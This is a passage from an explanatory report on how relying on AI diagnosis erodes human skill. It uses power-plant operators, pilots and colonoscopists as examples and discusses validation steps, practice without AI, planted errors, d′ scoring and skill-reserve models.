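| Confirm the AI's diagnosis | Very little | A recommendation with an explanation taught no more than hearing "correct" or "not quite" (Gajos and Mamykina) |
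| Give a reason | Linking readings to a named fault, if the operator writes the reason without copying | No direct test found |
| Check independent evidence | Taking readings and testing one possible cause | No direct test found |
| Decide first, without later feedback | Practice in making a diagnosis, including any bad habits | No added learning about food (Gajos and Mamykina) |
| Decide first, then learn the true cause | The whole diagnosis | People without AI learned well this way (Gajos and Mamykina) |

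The prediction about deciding first and then getting feedback has the best support, but the people who learned well this way had no AI. An operator who knows that an AI diagnosis is coming may put less effort into the first guess. To get this benefit, a plant would have to give operators a reason to take that guess seriously, perhaps by sending back each repair report with the operator's first diagnosis printed beside the AI's.

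Another form of validation follows from Trattner's model, though plants don't seem to use it. The person answers a question that the AI's verdict doesn't answer, rather than judging whether the AI is right. In his example, the AI's verdict is that there isn't enough evidence that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, because the only trial tested trained athletes. The person then picks which change to the trial would alter the verdict. The right choice is to run it on people who rarely exercise, and the wrong ones include running it for ten weeks instead of eight.

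For the generator, the question could be which of four readings, if normal, would rule out a failing bearing. An operator can't answer that by copying "failing bearing" from the screen. In Trattner's simulations with an AI that was always right, such questions raised accuracy on an unaided test 90 days later by a median of 5.8 percentage points compared with asking only for a verdict. The gain ranged from about 1 to 14 points depending on the assumptions.

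The model also assumes that the person reads a correct explanation from a source other than the AI after every question. That is realistic in a training course but much less so during a night shift. The operator also still sees the AI's diagnosis first, so they practise ruling out a cause but not coming up with the possible causes themselves.

### When checking is the job

The argument that validating AI output doesn't preserve skill is weakest for people whose job, even without AI, is to check things. Without AI, a fact-checker still judges claims against evidence, and a code reviewer still reads other people's code. Checking AI output requires much of the same skill, so regular and genuine checking may be enough to maintain it.

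Gan and Gan build their framework around verification capacity, which they define as the ability to detect a specified error without the usual automated checker. They describe related work by Gan that uses 19,265 job task descriptions to separate producing a first version from judging whether it is correct and fit for use. An organisation that can always get first versions elsewhere may reasonably decide that its staff only need to judge them.

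Some evidence from working experts fits this view. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers, but not that of junior ones. Senior lawyers may have benefited because they have spent years judging other people's drafts and can tell which parts of an AI's draft are worth learning from. This support is only indirect, because the lawyers were drafting with AI rather than carrying out a required validation step.

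Validating AI output may not build or preserve skill, for two reasons. First, a fact-checker who reads the AI's verdict first can agree with it without opening the evidence, and the people in the four-week misinformation study were no better at judging claims without AI by the end. Second, checking may depend on skills that people acquire by doing the work. The programmers who learned a new library with AI had the largest gap on debugging, apparently because they had fixed fewer errors of their own. Reviewing may therefore be enough for someone who first wrote code for ten years but not for someone who has only ever reviewed.

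Jobs that look like checking can also involve several skills. Gan and Gan give the example of academic conferences, where some people write individual reviews and others reconcile reviews that conflict. Practice at one doesn't guarantee ability at the other. When the monitoring system fails, the power station operator has no diagnosis to check and has to make one.

### A protocol for finding out

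Trattner's paper on epistemic transfer sets out how to test what people keep from checking claims with AI. Researchers first test everyone without AI, then randomly assign them to one of four kinds of practice:

| Group | What people do |
|---|---|
| Answer first | See the AI's verdict and explanation, then record a judgement |
| Evidence first | See the evidence and record a judgement, then see the same verdict and explanation |
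| Active practice | Judge similar claims without AI |
| No additional practice | Spend the same time on something unrelated |

Right after practice, people in the AI groups judge new claims, with the AI randomly turned on for some and off for others. Perhaps one to two weeks later, everyone judges another set of new claims without the AI. The claims are new each time because people might otherwise remember the old answers.

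The protocol produces two numbers. The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) is the difference in later unaided accuracy between two kinds of practice. The Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) is how much better people do with the AI on than off immediately after practice:

$$\text{ETE} = \text{later accuracy after one kind of practice} - \text{later accuracy after another}$$

$$\text{TRC} = \text{accuracy with AI on} - \text{accuracy with AI off}$$

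A high TRC may only mean that the AI is good, not that its users have lost skill. In Trattner's made-up example, the TRC is 20 points, but people later get 70% right whether they practised with or without AI, and 60% if they had no extra practice. The AI users rely heavily on the tool, yet they have learned as much as people who practised without it. A study that compared them only with people who did not practise would have shown a ten-point gain, but not that ordinary practice gives the same gain.

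The protocol also sets a standard for claiming that two kinds of practice work equally well. Researchers have to state beforehand the largest difference they would ignore, then show that the whole range of plausible values falls within that limit. Trattner's own study, with a limit of five percentage points, could establish neither that judging first helped nor that it made no difference.

Answer-first users already have to record a judgement, much like operators who confirm a diagnosis. To test required validation, a trial would need another group that acts on the AI's output with no validation step, because only that comparison shows what the requirement adds. It would also need working operators, simulated faults they haven't seen before, and a gap of months, which Trattner recommends too when the concern is repeated professional use.

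Such a trial would also need many participants. Trattner's study ended with 474, and its results still didn't show whether judging first helped slightly or did noticeable harm. A plant with 20 operators can't answer the question alone, so several companies would have to run the same trial and pool their results.

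## What do practice without AI, simulators and planted errors add?

An organisation can act to protect its operators' skill before any trial of required validation, by having them do the whole task without the AI, on real work or in a simulator. This gives them practice at coming up with the answer, which most forms of validation leave out. Recent practice predicts how well pilots fly by hand, but researchers know much less about how well occasional practice protects diagnostic skill in people who use AI the rest of the time. Planting errors in the work has a narrower effect, mainly making people more willing to report a problem.

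Working without a useful tool also has a downside, sometimes for a patient. Simulated or recorded cases are therefore usually better where a missed problem could do serious harm.

### What the practice rules count

Some regulators already require recent practice. In the US, a reactor operator keeps active status only by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter (*Conditions of licenses*, section 55.53 of the nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations). That is 56 or 60 hours, little more than a tenth of a full-time job, so the rule probably affects mostly licensed people who have moved to other duties.

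Under the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses*, a shift counts only if the operator holds a position that requires a licence, carries out its duties and is responsible for them. An operator could do this for a whole quarter without having a fault to diagnose. The shifts would also count if an AI diagnosed every fault and the operator only confirmed its answers.

The requirement for operators who fall short is also mainly a count of time. They must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming, including a full tour of the plant and all the shift handover procedures. A plant representative certifies that they have done the hours and that their qualifications are current.

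The test of skill is in section 55.59, which requires every operator to pass an annual operating test and a comprehensive written exam. Operators also practise a list of tasks and faults, some every year and the rest every two years. They include loss of electrical power, a generator trip, an instrument failure and a malfunction of an automatic control system, and operators can practise them on a simulator if they don't occur at the plant. (A plant can replace the list with its own programme, based on a systematic analysis of the job, if the regulator approves.)

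Airline pilots have a simpler rule. Section 121.439 of the Code of Federal Regulations' aviation rules, *Pilot qualification*, requires them to have made three take-offs and three landings in the same type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, in the previous 90 days. Pilots who haven't must make three more of each under a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure, and the check pilot must certify that they are proficient.

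| Rule | What it counts | Does it test skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operators, each quarter | Shifts worked in a licensed position | No |
| Reactor operators, after a lapse | 40 supervised hours | Not directly |
| Reactor operators, requalification | Practice of listed tasks and faults | Yes, with an annual operating test and a written exam |
| Airline pilots, every 90 days | Three take-offs and three landings | No |
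| Airline pilots, after a lapse | The same number, with harder conditions | Yes, a check pilot must certify proficiency |

Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* explains that long-haul relief pilots routinely regain their landing currency in a simulator. This gives them some practice at landing but very little at navigating without a computer or working out why an instrument is wrong, the tasks that gave the 747 pilots more trouble. Airline pilots also have regular training and checks under other rules.

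The US minimum of three landings in 90 days is also low. The long-haul captains whom Haslbeck and colleagues tested had been landing about three times as often as that, and a quarter of them still exceeded the licensing limits. Meeting a rule about recent practice is therefore weak evidence that someone can do the task well.

None of these rules covers AI advice, and copying them could leave unaided skill untested. The nuclear rules require a simulator to closely resemble the plant's controls and instruments. If a plant puts an AI panel in its control room, a faithful simulator would presumably have one too, and operators could pass the annual test by following it. A test of unaided skill would have to include some faults with the panel switched off.

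### Encouraging pilots to fly by hand

Regulators can also encourage practice without setting a minimum. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, after an analysis of flights, incidents and accidents found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA warned that continuous use of the autopilot doesn't reinforce manual skills. It encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand when their workload was low, but did not say how often pilots should do so or ask airlines to track how often they did.

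Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) that the FAA was poorly placed to tell how often pilots flew by hand, or whether they did so more often than before the alert. The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines, and only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but nobody had analysed industry-wide data to check this.

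Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of them told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. This policy sounds much like the FAA's own advice, but the airline's senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. The pilots therefore got almost no manual practice, even though the policy allowed it.

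Formal checks did not ensure that pilots practised flying manually. FAA rules required pilots to show that they could handle take-offs, landings and abnormal events, but let them use varying amounts of automation. One pilot who carried out these checks for the FAA said that most pilots turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making mistakes while being graded. Operators tested on a system that has AI are likely to do the same, because using the AI is the sensible way to get a good score.

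The FAA gave more detailed advice in *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). It encouraged pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, in suitable conditions, and to practise with different combinations of the automation switched off. It also advised airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported the number.

The advice against quotas is reasonable, because a pilot who is short of hours at the end of the month might hand-fly in bad weather to meet the quota. But even without a quota, an airline can record how often its pilots hand-fly. Without that record, neither the airline nor the FAA can tell whether encouraging pilots to hand-fly is working.

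Some simulator practice did become compulsory. By March 2019 airlines had to train pilots to fly several exercises manually, including arrivals, departures and the loss of reliable airspeed readings, according to Scovel (2019), in *Perspectives on Overseeing the Safety of the U.S. Air Transportation System*. Nearly all the 747 pilots had had trouble with the last of these. Scovel, then the department's Inspector General, told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA had taken steps to emphasise manual flying, as his office had recommended.

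Airlines still mostly set their own policies on hand-flying with passengers aboard. The FAA's current guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), advises them to identify suitable opportunities for it, but isn't binding. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, reports that European policies range from full automation except during take-off and landing to turning the automation off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA is more cautious than the FAA about extensive hand-flying on normal flights. It wants airlines to assess the conditions carefully and use flight data to check whether manual flying makes flights less precise.

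That last recommendation is also useful outside aviation. A plant that turns its AI off for practice should compare the diagnoses made on those days with the repair reports, partly to find out how much accuracy it loses without the AI.

This evidence doesn't show whether the FAA's encouragement improved anyone's skill, because the auditors found no reliable count of hand-flying and the FAA did not test a representative group of pilots before and after. It does show how easily an organisation can assume that people are practising because they are allowed to. The incentive to let practice lapse also grows as automation improves. In Gan and Gan's economic model, the better an automated checker is, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working. An organisation that weighs only expected costs may then choose to maintain less skill, even if its managers know exactly what will happen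 when the checker fails.

### Giving the task back for ten minutes

A short return to manual work can make people better at supervising a machine. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. In three 30-minute sessions of a simulated flying task, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine readings, and they had to notice when it failed to deal with a problem.

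At first, all the groups missed many of the automation's failures. Halfway through the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then gave it back to the automation. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly had to take it over. A comparison group left the task automated throughout. Both groups that used manual control caught significantly more failures afterwards.

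This is encouraging because ten minutes is a short time to set aside. A plant could do something similar by having the AI occasionally withhold its diagnosis of an ordinary fault, or by giving operators who recently missed an AI error extra cases to diagnose without the AI.

But the experiment measured errors caught while the automation was on, during the same series of sessions. The participants may simply have started paying attention to the engine readings again. A few minutes of manual work could restore an operator's attention for the rest of a shift without much improving a diagnostic skill that has been declining for two years.

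### Refreshers and simulators

Experiments on refresher training address retained skill more directly. *Counteracting Skill Decay* (Kluge and Frank, 2014) studied different refreshers for people who had learned a start-up procedure for a simulated process plant. The refreshers included practising the procedure, demonstrating it in a test, rehearsing it mentally and answering questions about it. The results support using refreshers to limit skill loss.

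Operators can do mental rehearsal and tests without a simulator, which makes both appealing for a plant. They suit a start-up procedure, where the steps are known in advance. They suit fault diagnosis less well, because the operator has to decide which explanation fits an unfamiliar set of readings. Reciting the symptoms of a failing bearing, for example, would be a poor substitute for working through a case in which the bearing might be fine.

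Simulated cases have a known right answer, which real work often lacks. This makes reliable feedback possible, and such feedback helped people learn in the meal experiments. A plant could provide it by saving the sensor readings from past faults, removing the AI's diagnosis and asking operators what was wrong before showing them the repair report. Ten such cases a month, at 15 minutes each, would take two and a half hours, and could include faults that an operator might otherwise see once in ten years.

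Some evidence from medicine suggests that simulation can replace part of ordinary experience. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review by McGaghie and colleagues, in which simulation with deliberate practice outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills. Gan and Gan caution that organisations still have to check, for each task, whether designed exercises cover the same range of cases as routine work.

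Simulator practice can become too predictable. If every session at the power station features a failing bearing, operators will learn to expect that fault. The DOT Office of Inspector General describes a 2013 NASA study that gave pilots abnormal events both in the scripted form airlines use for training and in less predictable conditions. Pilots' responses to the familiar versions did not necessarily carry over to the others. The researchers recommended turning the automation off during training so that pilots learn to recognise a problem without its alerts.

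The simulator must also match the equipment closely enough. In March 2019, after two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Scovel testified that existing simulators did not fully replicate the aircraft and that no US airline yet had a MAX simulator. Saved sensor readings are similarly limited, because they let an operator practise interpreting data but not deciding where to put a handheld sensor or noticing an odd smell. A recorded colonoscopy lets a doctor practise noticing polyps, but not moving the camera to look behind a fold.

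For trainees, the order of practice may matter as well as the amount. In 2014 Airbus announced an A350 training plan that devoted the first simulator session to manual flying, so that pilots would learn to control the aircraft before they used its automation. A plant could similarly have new operators diagnose saved faults before they see the AI panel. This could plausibly prevent never-skilling, but the announcement isn't evidence that it works.

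### Planted errors

Airport security has long given screeners practice at finding rare threats during ordinary work. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which bags have one. After the screener responds, a message reveals that the threat was fictional and whether they found it, so nobody searches the real bag for it. The software also records how many of these threats each screener finds.

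Laboratory research suggests why this could help. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) found that people missed far more targets when only 1% or 2% of images contained one than when half did. Their ability to distinguish targets from other objects (d′) stayed about the same, but they became less ready to report one. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped them stay ready to report targets later, when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

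The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from changing what people expect. That matters a great deal for airport screening, because a screener who has never seen a real bomb has every reason to expect the next bag to be safe. It is much weaker support for the idea that planted errors preserve diagnostic skill. Targets were also much more common in the laboratory bursts than in a normal day's work, so the bursts don't show how well an occasional planted weapon works.

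An airport screener using threat image projection has to find the threat in the bag, whereas a power station operator checking a planted AI error would see a wrong diagnosis and only have to reject it. To practise the whole task, the operator would also have to identify the actual fault. Planting a fault that the AI appears to miss would be closer to the screener's task, because the operator would have no diagnosis to start from.

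Planted errors also make the AI look worse than it is. Suppose operators validate four diagnoses a month before shutdowns and the AI is right 95% of the time. Adding one planted error a month raises the share of wrong diagnoses they see from 5% to 24%. Operators would be right to become more suspicious of the diagnoses they see, but they might also start rejecting more of the AI's correct ones.

Planted errors could also make operators reject more of the AI's right answers. If the AI gets 5% of real diagnoses wrong, and planted errors raise the share of those mistakes that operators catch from 50% to 80%, operators correct 1.5 more mistakes per hundred real diagnoses. That gain in accuracy disappears if they also reject an extra 1.6% of the AI's right answers. The plant would need to record how often operators miss the AI's mistakes and how often they reject its right answers, and weigh the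 harm each does.

Planted errors also have to resemble the ones the AI makes. Operators who are shown obvious mistakes learn to look for obvious mistakes, and they soon recognize the planted cases if there are only a few. Someone must also be able to withdraw each error before it does harm. A message on an X-ray screen can do that in a second, but a false diagnosis in a patient's record could reach another doctor or delay treatment. Hospitals would do better to plant errors in old cases that doctors review away from the clinic.

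### AI-off sessions in medicine

Medical training in AI now has to address people who ignore a useful tool as well as those who depend on it. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's 2026 curriculum for the safe and effective use of AI in endoscopy discusses algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a tool that could help. Pedersen and colleagues suspect this aversion in some of their experienced doctors. An AI-off session could help with both problems if doctors then saw what the AI would have found. Doctors who had missed a polyp would have a reason to use the AI, and those who had missed nothing would know that they could still search without it.

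The colonoscopy studies come closest to testing regular work without AI. Doctors in both Poland and Japan kept doing many procedures unaided, yet unaided detection fell only in Poland. Neither study compared doctors who had regular unaided sessions with doctors who had none, so the sessions may have prevented a larger fall in Poland or made no difference in Japan. But the Polish result suggests that turning the AI off for some patients may not be enough to preserve skill. Those doctors had no special instructions to search harder when the AI was off, as far as the study reports, and got no feedback on what they had missed.

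Whether practice without AI is acceptable depends on what patients lose. At the rates in the Norwegian study, a less experienced doctor who did 300 colonoscopies without CADe would find a polyp of at least 5 mm in about 23 fewer patients than with it. Experienced doctors in that study gained nothing from CADe, so their patients would lose almost nothing from unaided practice.

Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving CADe first to trainees and early-career doctors because they gain the most from it, but these doctors also most need to learn to search without it. A supervisor watching the same screen could reduce the risk to patients during unaided practice, and recorded procedures could replace some of that practice.

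In the US veterans' study, CADe also helped doctors with high detection rates, so unaided practice may have a price for experienced doctors too. Take the earlier assumption that, compared with before the hospital had AI, doctors find adenomas in five more patients per hundred with it on and six fewer with it off. Let *r* be the share of colonoscopies in which the AI is unexpectedly unavailable, and *s* the share of the others in which the hospital turns it off for practice. If this practice restored all of the lost skill, the change in the number of patients with an adenoma found, per hundred, would be

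$$6r - 5s(1-r)$$

If the AI is unavailable 1% of the time, turning it off for practice improves overall detection only if the hospital does so in fewer than about 1.2% of the remaining colonoscopies. For a doctor who does 300 a year, that is three or four procedures, which are very unlikely to restore a skill that faded while Polish doctors were working unaided almost half the time. On these figures, AI-off sessions with real patients would lose more detections than they save.

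Doctors may be able to practice searching unaided without patients losing the AI's help. CADe could run silently while the doctor searches one part of the bowel, then show anything the doctor passed over before the camera moves on. The doctor would get immediate feedback, but the procedure would take longer because the doctor would have to go back to each missed spot. Doctors might also search less carefully if they knew CADe would show them what they missed, so hospitals would need to test this approach before relying on it.

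In other work, practising without the AI is less risky. If a generator bearing has a month of life left, an operator can spend an hour diagnosing it without the AI and lose nothing, provided that the alarms for immediate danger stay on. Practice also matters more if an organisation might lose its AI for good, through a failed supplier, a cyberattack or a decision like the one at the accounting firm. A hospital that expects to lose its AI for one afternoon a year can postpone difficult cases, but one that might have to work without it for months has much more reason to practise beforehand.

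## How can an organisation measure the skill it has left and the skill it needs?

How much unaided practice an organisation needs depends on how well its staff do the task now, how fast that skill fades, and how well they would have to do it if the AI failed. Gan and Gan describe how to measure all three by testing staff on cases with known answers. A day of testing can show that a crew is far below the level it needs, but usually not whether one operator has got slightly worse over a year. This imprecision would also make it hard to test whether required validation preserves skill.

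### Scoring a test with the AI off

Suppose the power station has saved sensor readings from 100 occasions when a bearing was failing and 100 when the bearings were sound. An operator studies all 200 without the AI, catches 50% of the failing bearings and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The 50% means little by itself, because an operator who flagged everything would catch every failing bearing. The sensitivity index, d′, combines the two rates:

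$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1.28 for 90% and −1.645 for 5%. This operator's d′ is therefore 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. Catching 90% of failing bearings with the same false-alarm rate would require a d′ of 2.926. Guessing gives a d′ of 0.

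The same d′ can produce very different results, depending on how ready the operator is to raise an alarm:

| False alarms | Failing bearings caught if d′ is 1.645 | Failing bearings caught if d′ is 2.926 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 73% |
| 5% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 79% | 98% |

A plant that recorded only the bearings caught could mistake an operator who had started flagging bearings on less evidence for one who had become more skilled. AI advice can cause this change. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Those who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than those without AI, by 0.19 to 0.34 standard deviations depending on the design. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. For the operator above, a shift of 0.34 standard deviations would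 raise the share of failing bearings caught from 50% to 63%, and false alarms from 5% to about 10%, with no change in skill.

d′ suits a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bearing is failing. An operator who has to choose among a dozen possible causes also needs a score for naming the right one, since it is possible to notice that something is wrong and still blame the wrong part. Gan and Gan would treat each distinct skill as a separate task with its own requirement.

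The test cases should also resemble those staff would face during an outage. If the AI fails because the plant has installed a new type of pump, a test on the old pumps will make the operators look better prepared than they are.

### Why a detection rate can't separate skill from effort

Hospitals already record adenoma detection rates (ADR), but ADR is an ambiguous measure of skill because it depends on both how carefully a doctor searches and how well the doctor recognises what comes into view. Suppose a doctor looks directly at 80% of adenomas and recognises 90% of those, and so finds 72%. The share found would drop to 58% if the doctor hurried and looked at only 64%, or if the doctor searched as carefully as before but recognised only 72% of the adenomas seen. ADR would fall in both cases, and the hospital could not tell from it which had happened.

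According to *A prospective study evaluating an artificial intelligence-based system for withdrawal time measurement*, each extra minute spent withdrawing the camera, up to 13 minutes, can raise ADR by 6%. If that is a relative increase, withdrawing four minutes faster would lower an ADR of 28.4% to about 22.5%, nearly the whole fall seen in Poland. Four minutes is a large cut when the standard minimum is six, so haste could explain some of that fall but probably not all of it.

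The Polish paper gives no withdrawal times. The Norwegian registry recorded them only for patients who had no biopsy or polyp removal, so Pedersen and colleagues left withdrawal times out of their statistical models.

ADR also doesn't count false alarms. A doctor who removes anything doubtful will find more adenomas without being any better at telling them from harmless tissue. Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that in Troya's eye-tracking experiment, doctors using AI mistook normal bowel lining for polyps more often.

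The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is also too noisy to track one doctor. Zhou notes that the Polish study had too few colonoscopies to analyse each doctor separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's ADR from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies by that doctor before the change and another 820 after it.

People who don't try will also get a low d′, so switching to that measure does not by itself solve the problem of effort. It is better to measure both what staff can do and what they normally do. The hospital can give staff a reason to try hard on a test without the AI, then compare their scores with their detection in routine unaided work. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit detection in unaided work separately from work done with AI.

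If test scores hold steady while routine detection falls, the likely causes are less effort, changed habits or a different mix of patients, and retraining would be the wrong remedy. If both fall, lost skill is much more likely to be the cause, though a test on recorded videos wouldn't show whether operators had become worse at handling the camera.

### Adding up what people and the AI contribute

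To work out how much skill staff need, Gan and Gan treat the AI, trained skill and what an untrained person could notice as separate sources of evidence. If the sources are independent, their contributions add up in units of d′ squared:

$$d'^2 = \text{untrained baseline} + \text{trained skill} + \text{AI}$$

In one of their examples, staff working alone catch 50% of errors with 5% false alarms, so their d′² is 2.71. An untrained person would score 0.25, which leaves 2.46 for trained skill. The AI adds 6.25 to the staff's 2.71, for a total of 8.96. This gives a d′ of 2.99, and people and AI together catch 91.1% of errors.

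To catch 90% without the AI, the staff would need a trained skill of 8.31, about 3.4 times what they have. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 90% therefore takes a much more than proportional increase in skill. If the organisation can tolerate a higher false-alarm rate of 20% during an outage, catching 90% takes a skill of 4.26.

The same calculation can reveal automation bias. The AI alone would catch about 80% of errors. If staff using it caught only 82% instead of the predicted 91%, they would be adding little, either because they notice the same things as the AI or because they defer to it. Some shortfall is normal if the AI gives only a yes or no, since staff can't tell how strong its evidence is. Testing the AI on fresh cases from current work can also show that it has become less accurate before anyone has declared a fault.

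### How much skill to hold in reserve

Skill that is sufficient today may not last through a long outage. Gan and Gan describe the change from one period to the next as

$$K_{t+1} = qK_t + u_t$$

where *K* is trained skill, *q* is the share that survives the period, and *u* is what new practice and training add. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period, *q* is 0.9, and they have to replace a tenth of it each period just to stay level.

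A plant can estimate *q* by testing its staff, waiting through an interval with little practice and testing them again. Operators who were lucky on the first test will tend to do worse on the second even if they have lost no skill, so comparing the scores directly overstates how fast skill fades. Gan and Gan correct for this by splitting each test into two halves and using one half to remove the effect of luck on the other. They also want the plant to record the diagnoses people make, since attending a course doesn't show that anyone learned anything.

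The reserve calculation then asks how much skill staff need at the start of an outage to still have enough before new training takes effect. Suppose the plant needs a skill of 1, staff lose 10% each period, and training that begins when the AI fails first counts four periods later. The staff have to cope with the present period and the next three. If they start at exactly 1, they fall to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729. To still have 1 in the last of those periods, they must start at

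$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} \approx 1.372$$

In the earlier example, staff who catch 50% of errors when the outage begins would catch only 41% by the fourth period. To stay at or above 50% throughout, they would need to catch about 60% at the start. An annual test with a pass mark of 50% would therefore be too lenient.

Training already under way reduces the reserve needed. If a trainee qualifies one period into the outage and adds 0.2 to the crew's skill, the starting requirement falls from 1.372 to about 1.15. The calculation assumes that working by hand during the outage does not keep people in practice. If it does, or if the outage ends sooner, the requirement also falls.

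The 10% loss and the four-period delay are made-up figures, and the result depends heavily on them. A plant where skill fades by 10% a year and a refresher takes a week needs almost no reserve. A plant that can safely stop the generator until help arrives may not need any.

### Why a better AI can leave a weaker backup

An organisation could work all this out correctly and still decide to let its staff's skill decline. Gan and Gan simulate an organisation that pays for practice and training and also bears the full harm of every error it misses. It chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total expected cost. They compare three versions of this organisation, which differ only in how good their AI is while it works. The outage in each case comes after a long period without one:

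| AI | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with AI | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best AI catches nearly all errors while the AI is working. When the AI fails, the organisation's staff catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that untrained people would catch.

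The organisation with the best AI buys much less training because extra evidence helps less when most errors are already caught. Replacing untrained people with staff who have a skill of 2.46 raises the share of errors caught from about 47% to 72% alongside the weakest AI, but only from 99.1% to 99.6% alongside the best.

Over a long simulation that includes outages, the organisation with the best AI misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest AI. During outages, however, the organisation with the best AI misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Managers who care only about the average would be right to prefer the better AI, even though their operators will catch fewer errors when it fails. Managers who bear only part of the harm from errors will keep even less skill. With the intermediate AI, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when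 the AI fails, compared with 50% if it bears all the harm.

These figures come from a model whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration. In the model, staff lose 15% of their skill each period, the AI is unavailable a fifth of the time, and an outage lasts about eight periods on average. Few plants would buy a system that unreliable. The 21.5% is also the worst case, because the outage follows a long spell in which the AI worked. Across all simulated outages, the same organisation catches about 28% of errors in the first period.

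The result assumes that, while the AI is working, human skill becomes less useful as the AI improves. This assumption fails if the AI gives experts information that beginners can't interpret, such as an unusual vibration pattern. It can also fail if the AI is weak and the organisation only tolerates a false-alarm rate below about 2.3%, because each extra piece of evidence then helps more than the last, up to a point. But the assumption holds at any false-alarm rate if the AI and untrained people together catch at least half of the errors. Even where it holds, people may keep their ability to work without the AI if that skill fades slowly or if cheap training replaces the lost practice.

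*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reaches a different result by assuming that workers' skill matters only when the AI fails. In that model, a more reliable AI makes skilled workers less necessary because the firm has to fall back on them less often, but a more capable AI does not by itself have this effect. When workers can move between firms, a more capable AI can give a firm more reason to keep them engaged, because they have more to learn from it and the firm can use that opportunity to attract them.

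A plant can test which assumption fits it better by scoring its AI alone and its staff with the AI on the same cases. If the staff catch errors that the AI misses, Gan and Gan's model fits better, and each improvement in the AI should weaken the case for practice. If the staff add nothing, they are only a backup, and reliability matters more.

Gan and Gan also calculate the cost of requiring staff to always be able to catch at least 50% of errors without the AI. With the best AI, this rule raises the organisation's cost per period from 0.70 to 0.81 in the model's units, or about 15%. That is still much less than the 1.20 with the intermediate AI, so rejecting the better AI would be a more costly way to protect the staff's backup skill. The organisation can also set this rule without estimating how often the AI will fail, which a plant that has had one outage in ten years can't do reliably.

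### A trial of validation and practice

None of these calculations shows which working arrangement preserves skill. To find out, several plants could randomly assign operators to one of three groups for a year:

| Group | What operators do |
|---|---|
| Nominal approval | See the AI's diagnosis and confirm it |
| Decide first, with feedback | Record a diagnosis, see the AI's, and later get the repair report with both diagnoses beside it |
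| Scheduled practice | Confirm the AI's diagnoses, but also diagnose saved faults each month without it and then see the repair reports |

The first group shows what happens when a validation rule requires only a click. Comparing it with the second group would show whether more demanding validation preserves skill. The third group would show whether the plant could do as well by leaving validation unchanged and setting aside time for practice. The second and third groups should spend about the same number of hours on unaided diagnosis, or the trial may only show that more practice is better.

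All operators would get repair reports for the faults they handled. Otherwise, the second group might do better just because it had more information. Alarms for immediate danger would stay on for everyone, and an independent sensor would have to confirm a fault before a shutdown, so that nobody's safety depended on the group they were in.

Everyone would take a test without the AI at the start, after six months and after 12 months. Each test would use new cases with known answers, and half of the cases would be faulty. The operators would take the same sets of cases in different orders, as Trattner recommends, so that nobody mistakes a hard set at 12 months for a loss of skill. A separate test, with the AI on and some errors planted in its advice, would measure how many of the AI's mistakes the operators catch.

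Taking the tests could itself preserve skill. An operator who validates four shutdowns a month makes 48 decisions a year, while a single test has 200 cases. Three tests might therefore give the nominal-approval group enough practice to hide the effect of the rule. Withholding the answers until the trial ends would reduce this problem, and randomly excusing half of each group from the six-month test would help show how large it is.

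This trial would not show whether using AI causes deskilling, because every group has the AI. Gan and Gan propose a different design for that question, in which teams receive the AI in random order and take unaided tests before and after. Teams still waiting for the AI show how scores change over time without it. The organisation could combine the two designs if the plants haven't yet installed the system.

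### How small a change the trial could detect

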